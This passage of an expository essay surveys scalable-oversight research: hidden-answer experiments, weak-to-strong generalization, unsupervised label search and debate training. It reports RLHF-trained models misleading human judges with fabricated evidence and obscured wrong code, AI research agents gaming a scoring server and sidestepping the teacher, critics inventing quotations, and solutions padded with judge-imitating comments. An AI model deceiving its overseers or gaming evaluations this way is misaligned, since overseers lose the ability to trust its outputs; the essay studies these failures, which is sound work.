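The last comparison matters most. If a single model does equally well, a developer has no reason to train a team.

Choosing the questions is more difficult. If every model gets the same questions, the large ones start with nearly perfect accuracy and have little to learn. If each model gets questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time, all of them have similar room to improve, but the large models face harder questions. The experiment should therefore include both sets. After choosing the questions for each model, researchers would also have to remeasure its starting accuracy with fresh samples, because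 some questions will have landed in that range by luck.

Test sets need to be large because most of the gains in dispute are no bigger than about 2.5 points. That is the standard error of the difference between two models with accuracy near 80% on 500 questions, if their errors are unrelated. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.8 points. Several training runs per version would show how much the results vary by chance, and scores taken at regular intervals during training would show whether a large model had levelled off or just needed longer.

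The analysis could follow the example of the small study by Sagtani and Garg. Before the main run, they wrote down which comparisons would count and how they would describe a small effect. They also calculated how many points remained to be gained at each stage. On their harder test, fine-tuning gained 75% of the available points, and the reinforcement learning that followed gained about 1% of the rest. Reporting *ACC-Collab*'s results this way would show whether it adds anything after simpler training has made the easy gains.

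If *ACC-Collab*'s advantage over the single model, measured as a share of the remaining errors, stayed level or grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, researchers would have good reason to try it on larger models. If the advantage had almost disappeared by 32 billion, the published gains would seem to come from correcting weaknesses of small models. Tan and colleagues trained 63 models for their study, so a well-funded group could afford an experiment of this size, though most university labs probably could not.

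## Using known answers to test oversight of unknown ones

As models improve, people will want to use them on questions whose answers nobody can check. One such question is whether a model is right that the million lines of code it wrote contain no security flaw. Unlike the teacher's letter, this question has a correct answer, but no reviewer has the time or skill to find it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. A developer could train the model on the judgements of hurried reviewers or of a weaker model, but without the correct answers, the developer couldn't tell whether the training had worked.

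Researchers usually solve this by experimenting on questions with known answers and hiding those answers from the supervisor. Suppose a weak model marks solutions to the problem about Natalia's clips and wrongly accepts one that ends in 24. A stronger model then trains on that mark. The researchers use the stored answer, 72, only after training, when they count how often the stronger model is right.

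In Pang and colleagues' method and *ACC-Collab*, the known answer helps decide which output the model learns to prefer. In a hidden-answer experiment, the labels come from a fallible supervisor, and researchers use the known answers only to measure how much harm the supervisor's mistakes did.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used hidden answers to test ordinary RLHF. One model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs for problems that came with 34 tests on average. The first model's reward came from a reward model trained on either general chat preferences or people's judgements of similar arguments. The second was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a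 few simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how much more often they approved the post-training outputs, and what share of wrong outputs they accepted.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
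|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought that the training had worked.

The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so their mistakes didn't come from laziness. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The reward caused the problem, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

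People had only three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens, while those who established the correct answers had no time limit. The experiment therefore compares hurried people with careful ones. It imitates overworked reviewers well, but it is a weaker imitation of people supervising a system that knows more than any of them.

### A weak model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. At OpenAI, they first trained the small model on known answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the known answers, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. The share of the performance gap recovered is

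$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on known answers 80%, the student has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 75% of the gap. A student that only reproduced its teacher's answers would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest teacher, the largest student recovered about 25%, and nearly 80% when an extra loss term reinforced its own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when they were close in size to their teachers and almost nothing with the smallest teachers. On the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models, students recovered only about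 10%. This last result is discouraging for open-ended tasks, where training often depends on reward models.

A student model can outperform its smaller teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs. The teacher's labels mostly indicate which task to do, and its peculiar mistakes are hard to copy. With longer training, however, the student starts to copy them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for the same warning.

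Hidden answers can also influence an experiment without being used as labels. When Burns and colleagues used them to choose when to stop training on the language benchmarks, the share recovered rose by 15 percentage points. They call this cheating, because nobody could do it on a task without known answers. They also admit that they checked their methods against known answers many times, although they held out their largest model and about half the language tasks until late in the project.

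The same problem arose when Anthropic gave this research to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two researchers spend seven days tuning existing methods on chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The researchers recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%. The agents couldn't see the answers, but they could submit predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as they liked.

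Every score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the lucky ones. They also found ways to ignore the teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one agent noticed the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it every time. The researchers disqualified such entries.

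The best legitimate method also recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, so its success wasn't due only to the quirks of one dataset. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. They think a better implementation might do more. The agents also reached 97% while able to keep checking their progress, which they couldn't do on a task with no known answers.

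### Labels without a teacher

If the student already knows more than its teacher, a developer could leave out the teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. The score of a set is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I$$

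Here $x_i$ is a statement, $y_i$ is its true-or-false label, and $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to that label given the other labeled statements. $I$ is the number of contradictions, such as marking both 72 and 24 as correct answers to Natalia's problem, and α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

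The next table gives the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on known answers and on ICM's labels.

| | Known answers | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Marking GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On the last task, people were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have limited the model's performance. The results looked so good that the researchers suspected the known answers had leaked into the method. They deleted those answers from the files and ran the method again, and a colleague repeated the work with separate code.

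They also trained a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model based on ICM's labels. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. This comparison had no known answers, so another reward model scored both assistants, which makes the result weaker evidence than the table.

ICM can find only ideas that are already natural to the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Missing such an arbitrary preference is harmless, but a more serious failure is possible, because labels based on what most people believe could fit together just as well as labels based on what is true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate and some other forms of self-improvement also work by favoring the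 behavior that is most coherent according to the pretrained model, so they may have the same weakness.

### Debating in front of a judge

Another approach is to help the supervisor by having two models argue. These debates are meant to help a judge decide which answer is right, unlike the discussions in *ACC-Collab*.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted from it. At each turn, a program sampled two speeches for the same side and continued the debate from both. The speech that left the judge more confident in that side became the preferred output. The researchers trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that also accounted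 for the size of the difference in confidence.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although the reward never depended on which answer was correct. Training a single model to argue for an assigned answer did not clearly improve accuracy. Over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after reading a debate, 75% after reading arguments for both sides by models that hadn't seen each other's speeches, and 68% after reading only one side. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading both sides, and rebuttals added little.

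The experiment did use known answers in one way, since one debater always defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. On a question that nobody can answer, both debaters might be defending something false.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by letting the model write its own solution. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition math, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played two roles, writing solutions and criticizing them. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favored the solution, its writer got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only for evaluation, except in a comparison run that trained on them.

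| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. Without the critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall. Before a third of the training in that run was over, about 90% of solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop, so this stability could be worth more than the two extra points of accuracy.

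The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited its comments to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solutions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate improves a weak judge's labels only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Checking whether the critic is better also requires known answers.

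People may benefit more from debate than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know, and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken view. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert left it at about 50%. Debate helped, but guessing would give 50%, so people still made many mistakes. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

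### From hidden answers to missing ones

These results apply to unanswered questions only if those questions resemble the answered ones, and there is good reason to doubt this. Questions with settled answers are probably easier, since people have already managed to answer them. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one in subjects less precise than mathematics.

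Pretraining data also contains many settled questions, or similar ones, so a weak teacher may only need to elicit what the student learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues tested this with an image model pretrained without any labels, and it still did much better than its weak teacher. This suggests that earlier exposure to the answers doesn't fully explain the student's advantage, at least for images.

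The most worrying difference is that the model and its supervisor may share a mistake. Doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid until researchers showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained on the old textbooks would have agreed with the doctors supervising it, and two copies of it might never have raised the bacterium in a debate. A test written today would catch the error because the answer is now known. Questions get settled partly because somebody has found the shared mistakes, so a test made of settled questions will tend to underestimate how common such mistakes are. These mistakes also don't average out in training, because they push in the same direction.

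Weak-to-strong experiments may underestimate this problem for another reason. Large models have trouble imitating a small model's errors, but they may become very good at predicting human errors because they learn from human writing. A future model could learn to give the answer its supervisors expect even when it could have given a better one.

Still, researchers can measure these failures only on questions with known answers. Without those answers, the models that misled their judges would have appeared to succeed. A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. If a method fails when the answers are merely hidden, there is little reason to trust it when they are unknown. A method that passes may have had an easy test, so it makes sense to make the tests harder.

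In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers to test methods that train without labels, or with labels only on easy questions. In one test, they added features unrelated to correctness to math solutions, such as extra exclamation marks or a character who agreed with the solution. The most noticeable features lowered accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. In another test, the methods had to recognize malicious computer commands after training on commands that were 99% or all harmless, as they might be in real security work. None of the methods was reliable across the tests, and combining them helped only partly.

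Other proposals change the supervisor or the model. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight-year-olds supervise today's best models. They also suggest checking whether a reward model trained on weak labels still works once another model trains against it. Kenton and colleagues instructed their model to give wrong answers, and debate training overcame the instruction. They call this a mild test and propose repeating it with models that learned to misbehave during training, which may be harder to correct.

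Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions in the test that comes closest to the teacher's letter. A good method should be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions, which have no correct label. The existing methods did worse on this mixture than on ordinary datasets. A method with the same fault could confidently label one of the teacher's two plans as correct, and there would be no hidden answer to expose the mistake.
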